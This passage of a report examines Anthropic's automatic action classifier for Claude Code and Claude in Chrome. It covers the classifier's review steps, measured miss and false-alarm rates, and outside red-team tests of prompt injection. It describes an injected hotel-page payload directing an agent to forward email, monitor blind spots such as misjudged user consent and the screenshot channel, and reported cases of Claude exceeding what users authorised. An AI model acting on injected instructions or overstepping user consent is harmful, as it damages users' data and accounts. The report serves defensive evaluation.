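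Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Actions that caused serious harm and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, which would make auto mode look better than it is. The safety system may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in the two groups.

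Many developers had already stopped reviewing actions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A sandbox would be a safer way to avoid the prompts, but it takes work to configure and interferes with tasks that need network access, so without an automatic reviewer these developers would often have no review at all.

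### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic first tested auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. It handles Claude's actions as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later.
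2. For everything else, a fast classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If it says to block, the model behind the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.
4. If the verdict is still to block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

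Like the LLM judges described earlier, the classifier is a language model with written rules, but it judges actions instead of incoming text. Its rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, including destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. For instance, a request to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise Claude to delete every branch on the shared server.

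In Claude Code, the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions. Anthropic removes the contents of files and web pages so that a payload in them can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes Claude's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action. The classifier can usually classify an action correctly without this material. If Claude is about to send passwords to an unfamiliar address and the user never asked for that, the classifier can identify the problem without the web page that prompted the action.

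The restriction means that if Claude cancels a job the user didn't name, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the right job or guessed. Anthropic accepts this in return for better resistance to injections. When Anthropic gave the classifier everything, the classifier got worse at catching Claude's own excesses. When Anthropic gave it only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

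### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic measured the first version on three sets of actions:

| | Fast classifier alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look reduces the false alarms from about 850 to about 40 and roughly triples the misses. Even 40 might be too many if a person had to review each one. In auto mode, most false alarms only make Claude retry, so the system can work with more of them than a human reviewer would tolerate.

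Anthropic calls the 17% the "honest number" because those 52 actions came from real sessions. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns users that the classifier may allow risky actions when their intent is ambiguous.

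None of the three sets measures prompt injection directly. The 52 actions came from Claude's own overeagerness, and Anthropic generated the 1,000 simulated attempts at data theft. But the classifier evaluates an action regardless of its cause, so the sets are still relevant to injections meant to trigger similar actions.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen attacks is more convincing because Anthropic had worked directly on the others.

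Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, tested prompt injection specifically, at Anthropic's request. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks developed against an older Claude model. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 succeeded. This is very little evidence about auto mode, because the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks off. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

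The same test, which Anthropic commissioned, provides more evidence about automatic review in Codex, the coding agent made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI. With full access, 137 of 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded (19.03%). With Codex's own automatic review switched on, 42 did (5.83%), so review cut the number of successful attacks by more than two thirds. But the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who could revise them against the reviewer would probably do better, as attackers did against the filters in earlier sections.

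### The change in Claude in Chrome

In the August 2025 pilot, users approved high-risk actions and decided which websites Claude could visit. Willison (2025) called this the most open-eyed approach he had seen, but thought it was probably doomed because ordinary users can't be expected to make good decisions about these risks. The later experiment with testers supports his view of users, though it involved coding rather than browsing.

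By August 2026 the extension had three modes. In the manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks again before leaving it or taking a sensitive step such as downloading a file. In the automatic mode, a classifier reviews actions such as opening a new site or typing into a page, comparing each with the user's original request. In the third mode, Claude acts without user approval or automatic review. Anthropic recommends this mode only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task.

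Suppose a user asks Claude to compare the prices of three hotels, and one hotel's page contains a payload with instructions to open the user's email and forward a message. In manual mode, Claude should ask before opening the email site because it isn't in the plan. In automatic mode, the classifier should block the action because it has nothing to do with hotel prices. If the payload only makes Claude report a false price, neither mode has an unusual action to catch.

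Anthropic describes the browser's check as the same mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode, but they differ in at least one important way. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the browser's check can see the latest screenshot. It probably needs the screenshot to tell what a click at a given point would do. But a screenshot can contain text that an attacker wrote, so the browser's check lacks the full isolation that Anthropic considers the main defence against injection in Claude Code.

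For the same reason, the false alarm and miss rates from Claude Code may not carry over to the browser. Anthropic's announcement of the browser change reports attack success rates at or near zero with all safeguards on, but it gives no rate of wrongly blocked actions, so customers can't tell how much ordinary work the safeguards block.

The classifier replaced only some human approvals. The permissions guide says that Claude always needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. It also bans some actions, including purchases, permanent deletions and creating accounts. Purchases used to need approval, and forbidding them protects the user better than any reviewer could but makes the assistant less useful.

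Anthropic's help pages are partly inconsistent about these limits. The safety page lists entering sensitive data as banned outright, while the guide allows it with permission. The guide also says that the third mode never pauses to ask, which is hard to reconcile with a list of actions that need permission in every mode. It doesn't explain which bans ordinary software enforces deterministically, which a user who relies on them would need to know. Software could block a payment page, but only a model could judge whether Claude is completing instructions from emails or web content, which is also banned.

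In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and team customers.

### The case for keeping a person on a few actions

There is a strong case for automatic review of routine actions. By Anthropic's figures, it catches far more than people do when they click through prompts, and its block rate in the experiment stayed the same however long the session lasted. It also lets an agent work for hours without someone watching. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more code changes for review, although the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

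Anthropic still doesn't recommend automatic review for everything. It tells developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It tells browser users to supervise closely, or consider going back to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic says that someone who already checks every action carefully might be worse off with the classifier.

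People also have information that the classifier doesn't have. The classifier's most common known error is misjudging what the user agreed to, and the user knows that best. For example, a finance manager knows whether the company has a new supplier, which the classifier can't check because it has only the words of the request. This advantage disappears if the manager approves without reading, so the number of approval requests has to stay small.

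Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent takes 300 actions a day and 3 of them are high-risk. If the user approves all 300 at five seconds each, it takes 25 minutes and leaves little time to think about each one. If the classifier handles the routine actions, the user can spend a minute on each of the 3 high-risk ones and still save 22 minutes.

Fewer prompts won't be enough by themselves, as the testers' 17% early in a session suggests. In the experiment, adding testers' refusals to auto mode would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. A reviewer who refused half of what the classifier missed would reduce it to 5.5%. Nobody has shown that people refuse that many when prompts are rare, include the source of the request and concern the reviewer's own money or files. Testing this would be more useful than another experiment on routine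 commands.

Those few actions should require approval even if the user forgets to change modes. Publishing needed confirmation in the Chrome pilot, but it isn't on the guide's list of actions that always need permission, so in automatic mode the classifier may be the only check on a post in the user's name. Anthropic's safety page still holds users responsible for anything Claude publishes or sends on their behalf. An approval step inside the publishing tool, as OWASP recommends, would show the user the post before it went out, even if the classifier had judged it harmless.
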